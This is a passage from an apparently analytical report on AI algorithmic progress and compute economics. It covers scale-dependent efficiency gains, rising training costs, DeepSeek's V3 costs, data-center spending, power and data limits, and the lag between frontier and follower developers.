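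Some of the changes that the MIT team treats as independent of scale may not be. Lourie and colleagues found that rescaling the signal before each layer (the top row of the first table) works better as models grow. A bigger example is mixture-of-experts, which the MIT team credits with a constant 2× gain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two other studies in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). One puts the gain at 7× for 10^22 operations, and the other at 20× for 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps rising with compute.

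So the 3,360× could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The finding that the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale has much stronger support. The team saw this within the range they tested, and Droppo and Elibol had already found the same pattern in speech models in 2021.

### Progress when the scale is fixed

Another way to separate ideas from scale is to test how much new methods help when models stay small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. It puts the transformer and mixture-of-experts in the second group. When the researchers trained small GPT-style models at two sizes, the compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods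 made the smaller models worse and gave roughly no net gain at the larger size. This trend is in the expected direction, but it does not demonstrate a large gain at the frontier.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, comes closer to providing a yearly rate. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. Larger scale can't explain the gains, because the model size and the target never change. Together with an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, the records imply a gain of about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or thirtyfold in all. Some of the winning tricks probably work only for this contest, so the rate for generally useful methods may be lower.

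The contest also excludes better training text, which is an important source of efficiency gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. With up to 10^19 operations, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 (1.24× a year), and six years of better text cut it by a factor of 12 (1.51× a year). Using the newest recipe and the newest text together cut it by a factor of about 15 compared with the oldest pair (1.57× a year), well below the 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

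Patel and Han give reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help. By contrast, much research on model design aims to keep enormous training runs from breaking down. This makes more compute usable, a benefit that a test on small models doesn't measure.

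Even with those reservations, the fixed-scale results agree fairly well. In orders of magnitude, a gain of about 1.6× a year is a little over 40% of the 3× rate. Larger scale could therefore explain about half of the measured progress in pretraining, as the MIT team's argument implies.

### What the headline rates count

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) goes further and argues that the best-known rates combine gains that will behave differently in future. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admits he has no experience of training language models, thinks that changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency by perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Further gains have come from better data, techniques for handling long documents, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning,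 which Byrnes considers important but doubts belong in the same exponential.

Engineering work on running the chips well is a separate category because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Gains from this work are also easy to count twice. If a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys many more chips, falls to 40% because of the extra traffic between them, and then gets back to 60%, its engineers may record a 1.5× gain in efficiency. But overall the company has more compute and the same efficiency as before, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5× by the growth in chips is double counting. Byrnes suspects this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put progress at about 4× a year.

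Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from engineering. The 5× works out at 1.26× a year, almost exactly the rate Patel and Han later measured for model recipes. The split is only a guess, but a rate of 4× a year for learning methods alone would be very hard to reconcile with these numbers.

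One reader listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT team never tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a 2× gain by itself. Gundlach replied that the study stops in 2023, before these techniques appeared. The objection therefore weakens Byrnes's argument, which extends the paper's conclusion to the present, more than it weakens the paper. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also saw signs that real changes of method had begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, and gave Muon and reinforcement learning as examples.

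The same reader collected published figures for the share of their chips' computing capacity that large training runs use: 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. These figures are evidence against the large engineering gains in Byrnes's first version, and Byrnes revised that part. But they support the point about double counting, because engineers appear to have worked hard just to keep efficiency steady as clusters grew.

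Others noted that Amodei's 4× was a guess about the current rate, and that he gave only 1.68× for 2020. Byrnes finds this speed-up unlikely because the easy discoveries should have come first. The counter-argument is that far more people are now looking for discoveries.

The most serious objection concerns reinforcement learning. If a small model with this training matches a much larger one without it, the training has saved compute, and leaving it out understates progress. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning can't explain the 3× rate, which is based on pretraining loss. That is correct, but a forecast of what finished models can do has to include it, as Ho's guess of 10× a year does. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Larger scale can't be the main cause of that improvement, which Ho attributes to better data.

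### Developers with little compute

If the largest efficiency gains appear only in the largest runs, small developers have gained much less from a decade of research than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the total gain from better methods at perhaps 20× for a run of 10^16 operations, less than the 32× that cheaper hardware would provide over ten years of Moore's law.

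*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Their compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered far more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

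The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The MIT experiments compare network designs trained on identical text. Mertens and colleagues compare finished models, which may also differ because some were trained on better text or learned from a stronger model. A small developer can get both advantages without a large budget, so its rapid progress depends partly on other companies continuing to train large models.

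The share of frontier progress attributed to compute is also uncertain. The compute figures for several large proprietary models are outside estimates, and the study excludes reasoning models. Its formula also gives each improvement in method the same value at every scale, so if a method becomes more valuable in bigger runs, the formula will tend to attribute the extra gain to compute.

### If compute stops growing

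In the LSTM comparison above, the transformer's saving rises roughly with the cube root of compute. When compute grows 5× a year, this effect alone makes efficiency appear to improve 1.7× a year. If compute grew only 2× a year, the effect would fall to 1.26×, and with no growth it would disappear. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth but keeps the old rate of efficiency gains will therefore be too optimistic.

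Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT results to estimate the extreme case, in which compute doesn't grow. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew at its historical rate, but only every 13 months when compute was held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer, so the doubling time would be much longer without another invention of that size.

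Scarce compute would also make such inventions harder to find. A method that will eventually cut compute needs a thousandfold may look no better than its rivals in a small test, so its discoverer has little reason to persist. The reverse also happens. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Researchers therefore need big experiments to tell which ideas are worth keeping.

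However, Forethought points out that because efficiency gains depend on scale, past gains are a less reliable guide to future ones, which could turn out larger or smaller. Each new level of compute may make previously useless methods work, and there is no reason to expect the next batch of methods to be as small as the last. If compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's, researchers might still have plenty of unexplored ideas.

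Forethought concludes that capping the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than a steady 3× yearly efficiency gain implies. It also concludes that restricting research while compute keeps growing would achieve less than supporters hope, because even a clumsy version of a good method gives a noticeable benefit in a large enough run.

Reinforcement learning could make these estimates wrong, because nobody has measured how its benefits change with compute as cleanly as the MIT team did for pretraining. It needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought also notes that with reinforcement learning, small models level off at much lower performance than larger, longer-trained ones. This suggests earlier growth in compute made the method possible, but it doesn't show how much more the method could improve models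 of today's size.

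## Why do the largest training runs keep getting more expensive?

A given level of AI ability gets several times cheaper to train every year, but frontier developers keep spending more to beat the previous year's best model. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5× a year and the compute in them 5×. A company that can repeat last year's result for a quarter of the price could keep the savings, so explaining the rise in spending requires explaining why developers choose to build better models instead.

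### How solid the growth rates are

Growth in training costs and gains in chip performance per dollar together account for the 5× yearly growth in training compute, and counting chips gives nearly the same rate. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and developers pretrained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Each generation of chip is also faster, so this amounts to a 160-fold increase in raw speed over four years, or 3.55× a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4× longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and multiplying the two rates gives 5.0× a year.

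There is less evidence for recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates for the most expensive run known at each date. That record rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or 2× a year. Growth of 3.5× a year would have raised it about 65-fold. Secret runs may explain the gap, but public data can't confirm that the old rate has continued.

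### When a saving leads to more spending

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If total consumption rises, they call it a Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI, where the cost of computing is falling rapidly but usage is growing even faster.

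Whether spending rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is a constant, ε, and the price of effective compute falls by a factor of k. Purchases then rise by a factor of k^ε, and spending changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). For a tenfold fall in price:

| Elasticity | Effective compute bought | Total spending |
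|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 100× | 10× |

Spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. In every row, developers end up with more effective compute than before.

For AI training, the elasticity depends on how much a better model is worth. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses invented numbers to illustrate how performance might rise with spending. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 60% for $50 million, or still spend $100 million and reach about 66%. Spending the full $100 million is the better choice if the extra six percentage points are worth more than $50 million.

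On Amodei's curve, doubling the budget always adds six points. The new method gives the developer six points at no extra cost, but the next doubling still adds six. If every point is worth the same amount of money, the most profitable budget stays the same, and the whole saving goes into a better model. That budget grows if points high on the scale are worth more than points low on it, and shrinks if they are worth less, for example because customers decide that existing models are good enough for nearly everything.

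Amodei believes that smarter models are worth more, since another tenfold increase in spending may raise a model's skill from that of an undergraduate to that of a PhD. Companies therefore put all the money they save from cheaper training into smarter models, and only their finances limit how much they spend.

Falling prices alone could explain the growth in training costs only if buyers responded strongly to them. If chips improve 1.49× a year and methods 3×, the price of effective compute falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and spending would grow 3.5× a year only if the elasticity of demand were about 1.8. But developers' revenue and their investors' expectations have also grown enormously, which would have raised spending even at constant prices, so we can't separate the two causes using spending totals.

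### The $5.6 million model

In January 2025, investors had to decide quickly whether cheaper training would raise or lower demand for chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that shares its chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, had prompted the question by releasing its V3 model a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemised the training cost. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which compute as fast as H100s but exchange data with other chips more slowly. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and the remaining training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total was $5.576 million.

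That cost is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

However, the $5.6 million covers only the rent for one successful run, not salaries, earlier research or failed experiments. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. Those totals overstate the cost of V3, because the same machines were also used for High-Flyer's trading and for answering users' questions, and could train later models. The full cost of developing V3 therefore lies between $5.6 million and about $2.5 billion.

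V3 attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to it. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss for any US company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Pessimists thought that if AI companies could train a model close to the frontier for a few million dollars, they would need far fewer chips.

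Amodei replied within days that people were wrong to compare DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, because the billions pay for whole companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that he considered clearly better than V3 at tasks such as real-world coding, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of the number that the major American developers had.

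Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as people should have expected. Amodei estimated that training costs for a given level of ability were already falling about 4× a year, and that V3 was weaker than the American models of a year earlier by perhaps another factor of two. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. If Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million, an eighth is $4 million to $6 million, which matches what DeepSeek reported. Amodei did see something new in a Chinese company getting there first.

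Amodei predicted that American and Chinese developers would soon use DeepSeek's methods in multi-billion-dollar training runs and get better models for the same money. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he added that DeepSeek would probably spend much more too.

Amodei had reasons to play the episode down, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost, either. But *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from RAND, a research institute that doesn't sell AI models, also describes efficiency gains as a natural part of AI development.

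### What developers have spent since

Cheaper training has not reduced demand for chips, contrary to predictions. Four companies that own much of the world's AI infrastructure together spent over $210 billion on lasting assets such as data centers and chips in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
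|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it cut that by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief still reported more demand than the company could meet (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The companies have signalled larger budgets for 2027, and Fitzgerald expects the total to reach about $1 trillion. Not all of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's figure, for example, includes spending on its retail business.

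Developers' budgets have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or about the 2023 total every four days. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

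If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year, Anthropic's compute would grow about 6× a year and OpenAI's 4.5×, compared with the 5× trend for training runs. But both companies mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI found in May that rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight, so the companies may not be getting the full benefit of better hardware.

Amodei's prediction that developers would spend their savings has held up well for whole companies but less clearly for single training runs. The most expensive run in Poleg's chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions, and much of the new spending pays for running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that customers' demand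 for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the number of tokens the world can supply is growing 3–4× a year.

The same rebound occurs with running models. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, Fitzgerald reports, but it raised the bottom of its capital spending range in the same quarter.

### Build time and power

Until recently, a developer could turn money into compute almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to about $30 million of chips without waiting, while buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. At $3 billion, the company needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to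 the wait.

These delays now matter to developers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. A company can build faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. But if a discovery made training more valuable tomorrow, most of the capacity that companies ordered in response would take about two years to arrive. Until then, developers could enlarge their training runs only by taking chips from other work.

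Epoch AI argued in 2025 that long build times would also make investors more cautious, because they would want to see what one round of spending earned before they paid for the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was then growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the build times and investor caution to delay that to about 2035. So far, companies haven't waited. OpenAI is tripling its spending this year, and Google has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Ordering years ahead removes the pause between rounds, but it means bigger losses if demand is lower than expected.

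Electric power limits how large a single site can be. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3× a year), and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year). Computing capacity per watt therefore improves about 1.4× a year.

If runs stop getting longer, increasing compute 5× a year requires increasing power about 3.5× a year. At that rate, a run that uses one gigawatt in 2026 would be followed by one that uses 43 gigawatts in 2029. All the AI computing in the world currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers can avoid the power limits of a single site by spreading a run over several, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, but they still need the same total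 power.

### Money

The big technology companies have paid for much of the construction from their own earnings, but those earnings no longer cover it. Epoch AI found that cash from operations at the four companies in the table plus Oracle was growing 23% a year, while their capital spending was growing 70%. If both trends continued, spending would catch up with cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Google and Meta did so earlier than their own trends had implied, although a European fine and chips held for resale added to Google's shortfall.

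Investors have become choosier about AI spending. Chittum reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its value in a day after its October results, and Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Microsoft's shares rose despite its heavy spending because its sales and profits beat expectations. Slow growth in Google's search business contributed to Alphabet's fall, so investors weren't reacting only to AI spending.

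Companies that run out of cash can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders charge 5.75% on most of that protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to absorb part of the losses if the rent goes unpaid.

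Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and by May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. But lenders have seen this kind of guaranteed borrowing work only during a boom. The guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also earn money from AI, so a slump would hurt them at the same time as the borrower.

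### Data

Bigger training runs also need more text. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the Abilene site could support a pretraining run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which by this rule would need about 115 trillion tokens, nearly eight times what DeepSeek used for V3.

The amount of text needed for training rises with the square root of compute, so if compute grew 5× a year, training would require about 2.2 times as much text each year, or about 260 trillion tokens in 2027 and 580 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, or roughly 650 trillion tokens, and projects that this supply will grow by only half by 2030. Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful.

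By this calculation, developers would run short of good text before 2029. They can repeat text, though the model learns less from each repetition, and Epoch AI thinks images, video and audio could triple the supply. They can also use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from attempts it produces itself. A text shortage would therefore make extra compute less useful for pretraining, but it would not stop compute from growing.

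### How long the largest run can outgrow the supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the largest training run grows 5× a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5×, the share of the world's chips it needs will double every year.

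The next table shows where that leads, with all AI chips counted in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 and expects the total to roughly triple to 48 million in 2026. After that, the table assumes growth of 2.5× a year, in line with sales. For the largest run, it starts with every chip in the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. It also assumes runs stop getting longer.

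| End of year | Chips for the largest run (5× a year) | AI chips in the world (2.5× a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 48 million | 3% |
| 2027 | 7.5 million | 120 million | 6% |
| 2028 | 38 million | 300 million | 13% |
| 2029 | 188 million | 750 million | 25% |
| 2030 | 940 million | 1.9 billion | 50% |
| 2031 | 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion | 100% |

One training run would occupy every AI chip in the world at the end of 2031, but this date depends on the assumptions. It would be two years later if today's largest run uses only a quarter of Colossus 2, and almost two years later if the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year. Longer runs would also delay it, because the same chips could do more operations, but Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

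The growth has to slow well before one run uses all the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute for training, experiments and serving customers combined. By the end of 2028, the largest run alone would need about the same share. A leading developer could keep going a little longer by outbidding everyone else for chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. Unless chip supply grows faster, 5× growth looks hard to sustain beyond 2028 or 2029.

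Meta's Hyperion, the largest data center now planned, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is about half the 7.5 million listed in the table for that date, so a developer would have to combine several sites to stay on that path.

Companies could avoid the slowdown by producing chips at a much faster rate. For the supply of computing power to grow 5× a year while chips improve 1.49× a year, spending on chips would have to grow about 3.4× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $11 trillion in 2029, about a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks even 4× growth would be feasible at that stage only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

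Forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong before. In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and advised the field to rely less on it, but training compute kept growing quickly. In an older forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run chip production could support in 2030 would use between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 operations, which also leaves a lot of room for growth. Starting from a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026, growth of 5× a year would lead to a run of 2.5 × 10^30 in 2030, near the top of that range.

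If compute growth fell to 2.5× a year while methods kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow 7.5× a year instead of 15×. To keep progress at its old speed, methods would have to improve 6× a year, even as the part of their gains that depends on larger scale shrank.

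## Does cheaper training bring more rivals to the frontier?

Cheaper training could speed up progress indirectly by bringing in competitors, but only if more developers get close to the frontier and the leaders respond by moving faster.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This is true of the largest budgets too, so the developers who spend most still reach new levels of performance first.

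Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on its best training run each year and a follower spends $100 million. As in the earlier examples, chips improve 1.49× a year and methods 3× for both, so each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute as it did the year before. The table uses the follower's effective compute in year 0 as its unit.

| Year | Follower, steady budget | Leader, steady budget | Leader raising its budget 3.5× a year |
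|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 45 | 156 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 89 | 890 | 38,000 |

Cheaper training lets the follower eventually reach every level the leader has reached, but it never closes the gap. With steady budgets, the follower matches the leader's first model after about 18 months, but by then the leader again has ten times as much effective compute. If only the leader raises its budget, the follower falls further behind, taking 2.4 years to match the leader's year-1 model and 3.2 years to match its year-2 model. If both raise their budgets 3.5× a year, the follower stays ten months behind.

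The gap can close if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. Once the leader reaches a ceiling like this, extra compute barely helps it and everyone else catches up. But in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can win nearly all of the reward.

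A tenfold difference in budgets is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. But the example assumes that its two companies have the same methods and learn nothing from each other's models. In practice, followers can save compute in several ways that a leader can't.

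### How followers catch up

Companies behind the frontier can read about methods that others have already tested, although leading American developers now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Most Chinese developers publish their model weights. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits this openness with keeping them near the frontier despite a shortage of compute. A new company can start from one of these models instead of training its own from scratch. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

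Just knowing that something is possible also saves a follower from spending money on dead ends. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program within seven months. Their program scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and needed roughly half the training compute. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

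Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. This helps leaders too, since they can pay more to attract researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaders also read the followers' papers. If both sides gain equally from an idea, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Copying doesn't remove the need for research either. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

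Distillation mostly helps the company that is behind. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94% on competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% on those problems, but only 34% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 72%. Narrow skills transfer most easily to a small model, so a single benchmark can make distillation look more powerful than it is.

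Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what DeepSeek used. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. In the example above, a threefold saving would shorten the follower's lag from ten months to about five.

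Some observers think distillation matters less than that. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and made it much better with more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. Copying another model's answers doesn't provide those tasks or the systems needed to train on them. But Chinese companies can buy many of the same tasks from the American firms that supply the leading developers. Sequoia Capital, a technology investor, agrees that Chinese developers have strong models of their own but argues that distillation cheaply closes the last part of the gap. Both accounts may be right, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and distillation is a cheap way to get one.

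If the leaders stopped advancing, followers would have no new results to imitate and would soon run out of stronger models to distill. They could still draw on published methods, experienced staff and open-weight models to make their own discoveries. Epoch AI thinks that, of these routes, only original discoveries could let a developer with little compute overtake the leaders, but it expects the leaders to make more of them because testing ideas takes so much compute.

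### How far behind they are

Entry has become much easier. According to a comment that Willison (2025) published, many Chinese companies got close to the best open-weight models in about six months, and some began only after DeepSeek's success. Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of capable Chinese ones in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

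None of the newcomers has taken the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model to set a record on its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and a lag of four months in May 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026).

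The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, with a method like the one behind Epoch AI's index, except that it estimates the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark. CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks in five fields, weighted each field equally, and chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied a similar method to a later model.

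Two other comparisons help show how much the answer depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), covers only cyberattack skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and counts back to the first closed model with an equal score.

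| Chinese model | Test | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyberattack skills | Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |

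In the independent tests in mid-2026, followers were roughly four to eight months behind the frontier. That is less than the ten-month lag in the example where budgets grow equally, so followers do seem to benefit from catching up more cheaply.

Models tend to do best on tests their developers can prepare for. On a public set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private CAISI test of converting a program from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The mathematics scores are also too close to the maximum to show a large difference.

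The gap also varies by skill. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's newest model on a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 steps. But Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of coding, research and office-work benchmarks compiled by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). Their company, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for its daily work.

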